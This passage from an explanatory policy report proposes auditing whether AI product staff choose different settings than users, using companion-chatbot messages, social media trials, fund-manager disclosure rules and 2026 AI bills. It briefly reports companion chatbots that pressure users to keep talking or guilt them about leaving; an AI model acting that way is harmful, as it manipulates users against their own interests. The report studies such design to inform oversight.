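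Raters also see an unusual sample of answers. Someone who spends all day looking for errors will remember many of them and may overestimate how common they are. But raters have little to gain from praising the product and lose nothing by warning their relatives about it, whereas an engineer with shares in the company has more reason to stay quiet.

The dozen raters can't show how common such warnings are, because the Guardian was writing about people who give them. Refusing to let a ten-year-old use a chatbot is also not very unusual, since only about one in ten parents in McClain and colleagues' survey said that their child aged 5 to 12 used one. Warnings to adult relatives are more distinctive. Finding out whether these warnings reveal anything would require asking a random sample of raters what they tell their families, and asking the same of people who check other things for a living,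 such as proofreaders or food inspectors.

### Executives' families as evidence in court

The social media trials of 2026 let lawyers question executives under oath, and the reports from court describe some evidence about families. The journalist Streitfeld (2026) connected the trials with the rules in executives' homes in *Silicon Valley Executives Are Tech Fans but Not for Their Own Kids*, but the reports from court don't describe any lawyer using an executive's household limits to argue that the executive thought the product harmful.

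In a Los Angeles lawsuit against Meta and YouTube, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM said that their products had addicted her as a child. Goodrow answered for the defence that his own children had watched for hours a day and were better for it. KGM's lawyer told the jury that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price, according to Channels TV (2026), which gave jurors a reason to doubt his account of the product. Goodrow may still have been sincere, like the Canadian financial advisers who bought the expensive funds they recommended.

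In March the jury found both companies liable and awarded KGM $6 million. It is unclear what weight, if any, jurors gave to Goodrow's testimony about his children. One juror told reporters that the jury disliked Mark Zuckerberg's changing testimony (Manila Bulletin, 2026). A lawyer for KGM emphasised the executives' testimony and the companies' internal documents (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026). Jurors could also have believed everything Goodrow said about his children and still found YouTube liable for what happened to KGM.

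Staff messages dealt more directly with what the company gave users. *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* (Hinchliffe, 2026) describes an email to Zuckerberg about filters that make faces look more attractive. A panel of 18 experts convened by Meta had advised that the filters could harm teenage girls. Zuckerberg thought that removing them completely would be "paternalistic", and Meta decided to allow them but not to make or recommend any. An employee with two children wrote, "I don't think it's the right call." The email records her disagreement with a deployment choice, but not whether her children used the filters.

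A second trial began in Oakland in August, when four states accused Meta of deliberately designing features to addict children. On the first day Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that predators had targeted his 14-year-old daughter on Instagram, according to The Irish Times' *Ex-Meta staffer testifies daughter, 14, was prey on Instagram* (2026). His testimony suggests that a parent's understanding of the product offers limited protection. Béjar had not kept her off Instagram, so an auditor who counted only which children had accounts would have found no gap.

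The most informative testimony for an auditor concerned a default setting, not anyone's family. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports testimony by George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, about "take a break", a feature that prompts people to stop after scrolling for a while. The team wanted it on by default for younger teenagers because few people switch such a feature on themselves. Managers refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko said, meaning the measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products.

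Volichenko stated the company's motive, which an auditor could only have guessed from a gap between parents' rules and a default setting. But he is one former employee, who left because he felt the company did not share his values, so an auditor would want to see the written decision. Meta turned the feature on by default for teenagers in 2024, after Volichenko had left. Mosseri objected in court to the lawyers' focus on a single feature when Instagram had launched many others for safety.

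No court decided how much weight this evidence deserved. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) explained beforehand that the Oakland jury was only advisory and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would make the final ruling. *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on 26 August that Meta had settled, ending the trial in its second week, before Zuckerberg could testify.

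## How an auditor could measure the difference

Evidence from executives' remarks about their children depends on whom journalists and lawyers chose to question. An auditor with access to a company's records could instead count the choices of all its staff and compare them with those of similar users. No one has tried this audit, but economists and AI companies have already used most of the methods it would need.

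### List the features that affect welfare

Before seeing any figures, the auditor should list the features and defaults that could leave users better or worse off. A company that drew up its own list could leave out whatever its staff avoid.

Research on companion chatbots suggests what an audit could include. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of companion-like behaviour, has categories for replies that present the chatbot as better than human company and replies that try to keep users engaged beyond answering their question. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that ended every turn with another question. When one man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, it pressed him to describe the feeling. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which studies teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends letting users delete the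 chatbot's memories and leave without guilt or emotional pressure.

Unprompted messages also belong on the list. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes a test of chatbots that follow up on earlier conversations. According to the project's guidelines, the messages would provide value for users and help "improve re-engagement and user retention". The Decoder reports that a chatbot could write only to people who had sent at least five messages in 14 days, and could follow up only once.

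A single feature can involve several choices. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes a companion system whose model has to output a special marker to stay silent. The software sends anything else to the user's phone without review. In another system, declining an invitation to play a game only delays the next one. A third holds back notifications during quiet hours. An auditor should therefore record whether messages are turned on, how often and at what hours they arrive, and what happens after a refusal.

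Some features, such as the question at the end of every turn, may have no setting. The auditor could ask the company to build one and offer it to random samples of staff and users, though some people will try it out of curiosity.

### Record what staff and users have

For each feature, the auditor needs to know the default, the current setting, who last changed it and when, and whether the employee was free to change it. Staff accounts may start from different defaults, or an internal experiment may have changed them, as happened with Claude Code.

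Collecting these records doesn't involve reading any conversations, but it requires a list that links employees to their accounts. Managers who got hold of this list could find out which engineers talk to a companion chatbot at night. An outside body should hold the list, match it to the settings and give the auditor only totals.

### Choose comparable users

An auditor should compare staff with users who resemble them in skill, purpose and intensity of use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how a company can estimate skill and purpose from its own logs. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. A Claude model read each transcript, sorted the session into one of nine kinds of work, inferred the user's occupation where possible, and rated their expertise from novice to expert. The rating applies to the task, so a senior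 engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. The researchers then compared sessions that matched in kind of work, value, month, subject and the user's broad occupation group.

Novices' sessions met the strictest test of success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. An auditor who compared engineers with novices could therefore easily mistake an effect of skill for an effect of inside knowledge. The skill ratings may also be wrong. Automatic records matched over 90% of the model's labels for sessions that involved writing or changing code, but expertise is harder to verify because sessions may be too long and complex for human ratings to be a reliable standard.

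Unprompted messages can increase use, so the auditor should match employees with users by how much they used the chatbot before the messages began. A user who chats for three hours a week with the messages on might chat for only two without them, and so would be a poor match for an employee who chats for three with them off.

### Fix the analysis in advance

Before opening the data, the auditor should write down which features and groups to compare, whom to exclude, and how large a gap must be to justify a follow-up. This plan should also include a prediction of the gap's direction, based on the company's incentives. An outside body should keep a dated copy of the plan in case the company asks for changes after seeing the results.

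A plan also limits false alarms. If an auditor tests 40 features that have no real gap, the usual 5% significance level will flag two of them on average. The auditor can set a stricter level or recheck each flagged feature with new data.

### Add comparisons where no money is at stake

Staff may change their settings more often than users do. To check, the auditor can include features that don't affect revenue, such as the colour theme. If staff change the default theme as often as they switch off messages, and users do neither, the difference in message settings probably reflects staff's habit of changing settings.

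This kind of control is imperfect because some of what experts know seems to carry over to unrelated products. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that chefs bought more own-brand headache pills as well as more own-brand salt and sugar. Subtracting the gap in a control feature may therefore remove part of the effect the auditor wants to measure.

The auditor should also apply the second test from the Bayesian example, by checking whether the gap disappears in a product whose maker earns nothing from extra use, such as the same companion sold to care homes for a fixed annual fee.

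### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company's companion chatbot sends unprompted messages by default, and users can switch them off. The auditor compares 1,500 staff with 1,500 matched users.

The auditor then randomly assigns another 3,000 matched users to two equal groups for an experiment. One group receives a short summary of what staff know from the company's own tests, which is that the messages bring people back more often but leave them no less lonely after three months. The other group receives a message of the same length that only explains where to find the setting. A month later, the auditor checks everyone's settings:

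| Group | Switched the messages off |
|---|---|
| Staff | 62% |
| Matched users, no message | 35% |
| Matched users told where the setting is | 35% |
| Matched users told what staff know | 53% |

With "off" as the option, the self-other gap is 62 − 35 = 27 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the figure would vary between samples, is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,500 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0176, or 1.76 points

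The 95% confidence interval is 27 ± 1.96 × 1.76, or about 24 to 30 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Giving users the summary closed 18 points (53 − 35) of the 27-point gap, with an interval of about 14.5 to 21.5. Reminding users that the setting exists made no difference, so the content of the summary must have changed their behaviour. Taste, working conditions or a habit of changing settings could explain the remaining 9 points. If staff also changed the colour theme 8 points more often than matched users, habit alone might explain nearly all of the remaining gap.

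Differences in information seem to explain almost all of why shoppers in different occupations choose different headache pills. When Bronnenberg and colleagues looked only at shoppers who knew every active ingredient and believed that store brands were just as safe, occupation made little difference.

### Why the informed users matter more than the gap

The 53% is the most important figure because it shows what users choose once they have the relevant facts, which is close to the definition of user welfare as people's own informed and considered judgement. The gap matters less because it compares users with a companion's engineers, who differ from its customers in ways that matching cannot fully remove.

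A gap of the same size could also arise when the default is right for most people. Suppose 37% of staff, 10% of uninformed users and 28% of informed users switched the messages off. The gap would still be 27 points, and informing users would still close 18 points of it, but 72% of informed users would keep the messages. In the original example, a majority of informed users reject the default, which is a good reason to reconsider it whatever the staff think.

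The experiment has to be large enough to show that most informed users reject the default. If 53% of 1,500 informed users reject it, the 95% interval runs from 50.5% to 55.5%. With only 500 users, the interval would run from about 49% to 57%, and the auditor couldn't be confident of a majority. The result applies only to people who resemble staff, so the auditor should repeat the experiment with a random sample of all users before recommending a default for everyone.

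The share of informed users who would rather not have the messages may be higher than 53%, because some people never change a default. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to allow for this. If a default only ever pulls people towards itself, anyone who chooses against it must prefer the alternative. People who keep the default may like it or may not have bothered to change it. To learn more about them, the auditor could switch the messages off by default for another random group of informed users. If 20% of this group turned them on, then:

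- 53% of informed users prefer the messages off, because they switch them off when the default is on
- 20% prefer them on, because they switch them on when the default is off
- the other 27% keep whatever they are given

Among the 73 people whose choice doesn't depend on the default, 53 (73%) prefer the messages off. Among all informed users, between 53% and 80% prefer them off. The method fails if some people reject any default on principle or make the same mistake under both defaults.

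A misleading summary could cause this mistake, so the auditor should write it from the original test results and include any benefits the company found. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews how to measure whether information has changed people's beliefs. It also discusses experimenter demand effects, in which participants do what they think the researchers want. A user who receives discouraging facts about a feature may guess that the sender wants it turned off. Checking the settings again after several months would show whether the choice lasted.

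Even a reliable majority doesn't settle what the company should do. The 47% who keep the messages may value them highly, so the best solution might be to give every new user the facts and ask them to choose.

### Using the gap to decide where to experiment

The gap is still worth measuring because an auditor can calculate it from account records, whereas the experiment requires a carefully written summary, thousands of users and months of waiting. Testing 40 features with 3,000 users each would take 120,000 users. The auditor could instead measure all 40 gaps and run experiments on the five features with the widest gaps. The auditor should also run experiments on a few features chosen at random from the other 35, because a harmful feature shows no gap if its designers sincerely like it.

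If the company won't allow experiments, the auditor could survey users about what they know and see whether better-informed users choose differently. Allcott and colleagues surveyed 18,000 households this way and found that the tenth of households that knew least about nutrition bought more than twice as many sugary drinks as the tenth that knew most. But knowledgeable people differ from others in many other ways, so this is much weaker evidence than an experiment.

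### Analyse conversations privately

To match people by skill and purpose, the auditor needs information from their conversations, which may include things they have told nobody else. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations without anyone having to read them. A model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic. The software then groups similar conversations and arranges the groups from broad to narrow. Researchers see only each group's description and size.

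Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside research groups used this system to ask their own questions about some 250,000 conversations each. The groups never saw the conversations, and they were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic found that the pilot was slow and costly, and that a badly worded question could cause conversations to be sorted into misleading categories. Such errors were hard to catch because no one could check the original conversations.

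Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. If an auditor asked a model how the chatbot pressures each user to stay, the answers would suggest pressure in every conversation, so the question needs an explicit option for "none".

The pilot's design would not have suited the whole audit. It excluded business customers, so researchers couldn't compare them with consumers. Each study also drew a new sample, which made it impossible to follow people before and after they changed a setting.

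Privacy researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results and could not. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that this settles whether users' privacy is protected. In *CLIOPATRA*, they showed on a local copy of Clio that private facts can leak through its layered protections.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, propose a system with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It adds random noise so that no single record can have much effect on what the system publishes. For any possible result:

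P(result with the record) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without it) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. The same guarantee can protect a count of employees who have switched a feature off. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, one person's setting can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most 1.65. A standard way to achieve this is to add noise to the count with a standard deviation of about 2.8 people. As a share of the group, that is 0.2 percentage points for 1,500 staff but nearly 24 points for a team of 12.

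### Small teams

The people who know most about a feature are often a small team, so figures for them are imprecise even without added noise. If the auditor had data on only 12 of the staff in the example, the interval around a gap of 27 points would be about zero to 55. With data on 40 staff, it would be about 12 to 42.

Small teams are also hard to keep anonymous. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted fake personal details in artificial conversations and checked whether they appeared in published summaries. Removing recognisable details and publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations stopped every leak the test could detect, but reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32. A minimum of 25 employees would exclude a team of 12 from the published figures. The auditor would also have to withhold some other figures, because anyone with the company's total and every other team's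 figures could calculate the missing team's by subtraction.

Combining all staff into one figure protects individuals but can hide the most useful comparison, which is between employees who work on the product and those who don't. Suppose 300 of the employees in the example work on the companion and 90% of them switch the messages off, while 55% of the other 1,200 do. The overall figure is still 62%. The difference between 90% and 55% suggests that people who know the feature best are less likely to want it, just as the gap in caesareans was widest among doctors with relevant specialties. But the 300 may also switch the messages off because they are tired of testing them all day.

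Teams also use products for different purposes. Anthropic (2025) found that its security team used Claude Code mainly to understand existing code, while the team that trains new models used it mainly to build features. The auditor should therefore match each team with its own comparison group, or at least check whether one large team accounts for the whole gap.

### Staff who know they are being watched

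Employees may hesitate to tell an auditor that they avoid their employer's product. Anthropic's survey of 132 engineers and researchers was not anonymous, and the first question in its *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the respondent's name. The company acknowledged that staff might have exaggerated Claude's benefits. Of the 207 people it contacted directly, only 31% replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

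Existing account records avoid this problem if they date from before the audit was announced. If the auditor has to ask employees, randomised response can protect them. Each employee privately tosses a coin, answers "off" if it lands heads, and otherwise tells the truth. An answer of "off" then reveals little about any one person. If 62% have really switched the messages off, about 81% will answer "off" (50% + half of 62%), and the auditor can estimate the true figure from that. This method is less precise than asking directly. With 1,500 staff, the margin of error on the 62% grows from about 2.5 points to 4. Some employees may still not trust the method, especially if their employer runs the survey.

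### How a company could game the measure

Once regulators or investors score companies on the gap, a company can narrow it without helping users, for example by ordering staff to use the public version with its default settings. If the share of staff who switch the messages off fell from 62% to 35%, the gap would vanish, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Targets for staff AI use distort usage figures in the same way. An order to use the public version can also be a sensible way to help staff notice faults, so it isn't proof of gaming.

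A company could also narrow the gap by hiring people who like the product. If it replaced 500 of the 1,500 staff with enthusiasts, only 20% of whom switched the messages off, the share of all staff who switched them off would fall to 48% and the gap to 13 points. The same could happen unplanned if people who like the product are more likely to apply for jobs there. More crudely, the company could hide the switch so that hardly anyone in either group finds it.

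The informed-user experiment is harder to game because users don't take orders from the company. In the example, 53% of informed users would still switch the messages off even after the company ordered its staff to leave them on. But the company could weaken the experiment by withholding test results from the auditor, who would then give users an incomplete summary.

Former staff provide one check, since they no longer have to follow the company's orders. But they may be more critical than those who stayed, because some left over their dislike of what the company does, as George Volichenko did at Meta. Their knowledge also goes out of date, and some still own shares in the company or have signed confidentiality agreements.

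Staff members' private accounts reflect their own choices better than their work accounts do. If 95% of work accounts had the messages on but only 40% of the same people's private accounts did, the auditor could reasonably suspect that staff had been ordered to keep them on at work. But looking at private accounts is intrusive and should require consent. Employees who avoid the product may refuse, and others may open an account just for the auditor to see.

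The auditor could also pick a past date at random and examine everyone's settings as they stood that day. This prevents staff from changing their settings just before the audit to influence the result, but it doesn't prevent them from following a standing order all year. It also depends on logs that the company controls. The dates of the changes may still help. If 400 employees turned the messages back on in the same week, the auditor should ask what their managers had told them.

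## Who could require disclosure, and the precedent of fund managers

An auditor can measure the gap between what AI designers choose for themselves and what they deploy to users only if the company hands over its records. The law already requires a comparable disclosure from American mutual funds, which pool money from many investors and pay a manager to invest it. Each fund must disclose how much each manager has personally invested in it. According to Ibert (2022), no other country requires this.

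### What the funds have to publish

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment funds, adopted the rule in August 2004, and funds had to follow it in filings from 28 February 2005. Once a year, a fund reports which of seven bands each manager's stake falls into, in a supplement to its main prospectus. The lowest band is for managers who own nothing, the highest is for stakes above $1 million, and the five in between are divided at $10,000, $50,000, $100,000 and $500,000.

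The SEC's *Disclosure Regarding Portfolio Managers of Registered Management Investment Companies* (2004) calls a manager's stake in a fund "a direct indication" of how well the manager's interests match the investors'. Several commenters on the draft objected that a manager with no stake may be just as confident in the fund. For instance, a 30-year-old who runs a fund for retired people has little reason to own it. The SEC kept the requirement but noted that funds can explain such cases.

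The bands were a compromise over privacy. Some commenters wanted the top band to start at $100,000, arguing that higher bands would reveal too much about managers' wealth, while others wanted managers' exact number of shares disclosed. The SEC also dropped its plan to cover managers' holdings in other accounts that they or their firms ran, because it accepted that the extra detail would not help investors. If more than five people run a fund, the fund has to report only on the five with the most responsibility.

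Funds must also describe how they work out each manager's pay, including any benchmark for judging performance. Investors can therefore consider a manager's private choice alongside their incentives. An outsider who learned that a chatbot's engineers had turned off its daily reminder for themselves would not know whether the engineers' bonuses depended on return visits.

### Do managers' stakes predict performance?

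*Portfolio Manager Ownership and Fund Performance* (Khorana, Servaes and Wedge, 2006) covers 1,406 funds, using managers' stakes at the end of 2004. Almost half of the managers had invested in their own funds, though the sums were modest. All of a fund's investors own part of it, so *U* was 100% and the self-other gap was slightly wider than −50 percentage points.

Funds later performed better, after adjusting for risk, when their managers owned a larger share of them. Performance was about three basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher for each basis point of the fund that the manager owned. A $1 million stake is 20 basis points of a $500 million fund, which would correspond to performance 0.6 percentage points higher. The same stake is 2 basis points of a $5 billion fund, which would correspond to performance only 0.06 percentage points higher.

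Measuring stakes as a share of the fund makes this result harder to interpret. If two managers invest the same amount, the one with the smaller fund owns a larger share of it, and Khorana and colleagues did find higher ownership in smaller funds. If small funds do better for some unrelated reason, ownership would appear to predict performance even if the amount managers invested had no bearing on it.

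Ownership was also higher in funds that had done well in the past, charged lower sales fees or had kept the same manager for longer. Khorana and colleagues therefore split ownership into the part such characteristics predict and the part they don't. Both parts were related to better performance, so the recorded characteristics can't fully explain the link between ownership and performance. Unrecorded characteristics might still matter, as they did in the Chicago house sales.

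### Does a stake reveal knowledge or change behaviour?

Managers may invest in their funds because they know the funds are good, or they may run the funds better because their own money is at risk. If the investment reveals what managers know, it is like the audit signal, and the precedent supports publishing what designers choose for themselves. If it changes how managers behave, the precedent is a better argument for making designers use the product they give to others.

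Research on risk-taking suggests that managers behave differently when they have a stake in their fund. Suppose a $1 billion fund is behind its rivals in June, and its manager considers a bet with equal chances of raising or lowering its value by 10%. Investors tend to move into winning funds faster than they leave losing ones, so a win might attract $200 million of new money and a loss might drive away $50 million. With an annual fee of 1%, the firm would gain $2 million or lose $0.5 million from these flows, an average gain of $0.75 million. Existing investors would take on more risk for no average gain. A manager with $1 million of their own in the fund would have a reason to hesitate, because they could lose $100,000.

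*Portfolio Manager Ownership and Mutual Fund Risk Taking* (Ma and Tang, 2019) found that managers with larger stakes in their funds took less risk. The paper measured changes in risk from each fund's holdings, to capture the manager's decisions and not just market movements. The relationship was especially strong among managers with the most to gain from taking risks, including those who had performed poorly and those whose pay did not depend on long-term results. We would expect this if the stakes restrained them. However, cautious people may also be more willing to own the funds they run, and their caution would be most visible where other managers take more risk.

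Some fund companies require managers to increase their stakes, which helps to separate the two explanations. A manager who buys because of company policy is not acting on private knowledge that the fund is good. *Managerial Ownership Changes And Mutual Fund Performance* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in ownership predicted a 1.6% increase in alpha the following year, and that this relationship was strongest among managers whose companies had required them to invest more. These managers also traded more, a sign of greater effort according to the paper.

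This is the best evidence that a stake changes behaviour, but the companies did not choose managers at random. A company that introduces such a policy may improve its research or supervision at the same time. More trading also doesn't necessarily mean more effort, since the Canadian financial advisers traded often and did badly with their own money. Managers who choose to invest may still know something about their funds, but we can't tell how much of the relationship between ownership and performance comes from that knowledge.

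It is also hard to tell whether disclosure changed managers' conduct. Researchers have no comparable public records of stakes from before the rule, and no obvious comparison group, because the rule applied to all mutual funds at about the same time. Disclosure could encourage managers to buy shares in their funds for appearances. Their investments would then be weaker evidence of their opinions, though they would still lose money if the funds did badly.

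The fund manager precedent is weaker for chatbots because the same feature can affect users differently. A daily reminder may comfort one person and keep another awake, whereas a 5% loss is 5% for everyone who holds the fund. Investors can also compare a fund with a market index, but there is no such benchmark for a chatbot's effects on its users.

### Powers that regulators and courts already have

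The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has the existing power that best fits this audit. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to provide information about companion chatbots, particularly their effects on children, including how the companies "monetize user engagement" and test for harm. The law behind these orders lets the FTC demand "answers in writing to specific questions" even if it doesn't suspect a company of breaking the law.

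The FTC's announced topics did not include what staff choose for themselves. But under current law, the FTC could ask a company what share of the reminder's designers have turned it off and what the company's own experiments found. The public might not learn the answers, because the FTC can't publish trade secrets and its reports often combine several companies' replies.

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers part of the same information. Platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to users' "physical and mental well-being". They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give the auditor "access to all relevant data and premises". The Commission can make them explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of their algorithms, and that testing would include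 an experiment on reminders.

The act doesn't mention employees' own choices. To obtain staff settings, the Commission would have to argue that it needed them to judge whether the company was complying. An explicit duty to report them would be clearer. The act also applies more easily to a chatbot inside a designated social network than to a separate companion app, which may be too small to be designated or may not count as a platform or search engine.

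California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of "catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models, normally every three months. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A summary might reveal that staff have a more powerful model than the public, but the developer wouldn't have to compare the two versions or say which is better for users.

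California's legislature would have to add user welfare to the law before the state could use it for this audit. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a company could report a version gap without its customers finding out. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

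Courts can order the disclosure of more kinds of evidence than any of these regulators can, but only after somebody sues. In American federal courts, each side can obtain "any nonprivileged matter that is relevant" to a claim or defence, as long as the request is proportionate. Families who say a chatbot's reminders harmed their children could ask for the experiments, the messages in which engineers discussed the default, and perhaps the settings on staff accounts. Employees' private accounts would be harder to obtain, because they are less relevant to the case and asking for them is more intrusive.

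A judge can also limit who sees trade secrets, and a settlement can end the case before the evidence comes out in open court. The Oakland case settled before Mark Zuckerberg could testify. Discovery is therefore better for investigating one feature, such as Instagram's "take a break", than for comparing many features every year.

### Proposals to put evaluators inside AI companies

As of early December 2026, no U.S. federal law places evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff supported the idea in a September article, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), calling for "truly independent monitors". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed placing evaluators inside companies.

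Of the three main bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare, only the SAFE AI Act would give this job to the government:

| Proposal | Who would check the models | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside each company | Models would have to meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Companies would need approval to release advanced models |
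| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

All three would also let the government block dangerous models. The two Democrats and one Republican behind the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November and, Targeted News Service reports, the draft text on 2 December. According to the outline's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would include civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger rules. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

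The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test models before "internal or external deployment", so they could see both the version staff use and the version the public gets. They would be well placed to notice a case like Claude Code's staff-only honesty rule. But the bill is about dangerous models, and a chatbot can pass every safety test and still waste users' time. Congress or the evaluators' agency would have to tell them to compare the versions and look at default settings.

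Independent organisations would need a clear right to the same records. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June 2026 draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that offers one model. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan says large developers would have to hire a licensed organisation and give it "sufficient access to company materials". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, could revoke the licence of an organisation that lacked independence. Independence matters because an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid upsetting it. "Sufficient" access would probably cover safety tests, but a company could reasonably dispute whether it covers the settings on its employees' accounts.

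*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, sooner than any of these bills could require. The commitment is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company that wanted to try the self-other audit could include it in its auditor's contract.

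### Publishing the differences

A disclosure rule for AI products could borrow from the SEC's rule on fund managers. For each important feature, a company could publish the percentages of its designers and of comparable users who have it on, in bands of 20 percentage points. It could add an explanation, as a fund can when its manager has no stake. If 30% of designers and 95% of users had the reminder on, readers would see "20–40%" and "80–100%", and perhaps a note that the designers receive dozens of test messages a day.

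The SEC's rule was cheap for funds to follow. The commission estimated that it would add two hours of work to each fund's annual update, plus half an hour of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. Compliance would cost an AI company more, because it would have to find comparable users and protect its employees' privacy. Reporting percentages in bands doesn't fully protect privacy on a small team. If the figure for a team of 12 is "0–20%", at least ten of its members must have turned the feature off.

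Some users may also mistake a large gap for proof of harm, and a company might protect itself by publishing a long list of harmless differences. The SEC faced a similar problem with conflicts of interest, and limited disclosure to those that a reasonable investor would consider important. An AI regulator could likewise limit publication to features that affect users' health, spending or time, and require companies to publish the results of any informed-user experiment alongside the gap.

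Version gaps are riskier to publish than settings, because a list of staff-only models and experiments would reveal upcoming releases to rivals and could show attackers which internal systems have fewer safeguards. A company could give the full list to a regulator immediately and publish it after a delay of, say, six months. Customers would learn about some short trials too late, but a company couldn't secretly keep an improvement to itself indefinitely.

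Publishing the figures also gives companies a reason to game the measure. A regulator could weaken that incentive by keeping the figures confidential, but users would then remain uninformed.

### Requiring staff to use the public version

A same-version rule would require staff to use what the public gets. The best argument for it is that fund managers' results improved after their companies made them invest more in their own funds. Staff would encounter some of the same faults as customers and have a personal reason to fix them. Anthropic's promise to put a larger share of its staff on the public build of Claude Code is a voluntary version of this rule.

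The rule would probably change designers' behaviour less than a stake in a fund changes its manager's. An engineer who has to keep the reminder on will find it annoying, but is unlikely to suffer as a lonely user might, and may own company shares that rise when people return more often. A rule that covered only work would also leave engineers free to use something else at home. *Impact of Managerial Commitment on Risk Taking with Dynamic Fund Flows* (Kaniel, Tompaidis and Zhou, 2019) models a similar distinction, comparing a fund manager who can invest privately with one who must put personal wealth into the fund or can't hold its risky assets outside it.

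A strict rule that no employee could run a build before the public did would do the most harm by preventing internal testing. Customers would be the first to encounter bugs, including ones that delete files or expose private data. Staff would also lose the use of stronger internal models in their work. A company could comply by releasing those models earlier, but that would be bad if it was holding one back because the model could help people break into computer networks. The rule would therefore need exceptions for testing and security, and companies could describe almost any internal version as a test.

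The SEC faced a comparable choice when it considered whether to ban mutual fund managers from also running hedge funds, which can compete with the mutual fund for a manager's attention and best trades. It decided against a ban, partly because investors might lose access to talented managers, and relied on disclosure and internal compliance rules instead. The case for disclosure is stronger with AI products, because early use by staff protects customers, while a manager's hedge fund gives the mutual fund's investors no such protection.

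A more limited same-version rule could keep most of the benefit. It could require executives and product managers to use the public build for their ordinary work one week a month, while engineers kept testing new ones. It could also require the company to release any staff-only improvement within six months of a successful trial, or explain to a regulator why it had not. Anthropic would then have had to say whether the trial of Claude Code's honesty rule had finished, and why customers should still go without that rule. Neither requirement would help with the reminder, because the engineers and the public already have the same version. For that, a regulator would need the figures on who had turned the reminder off.
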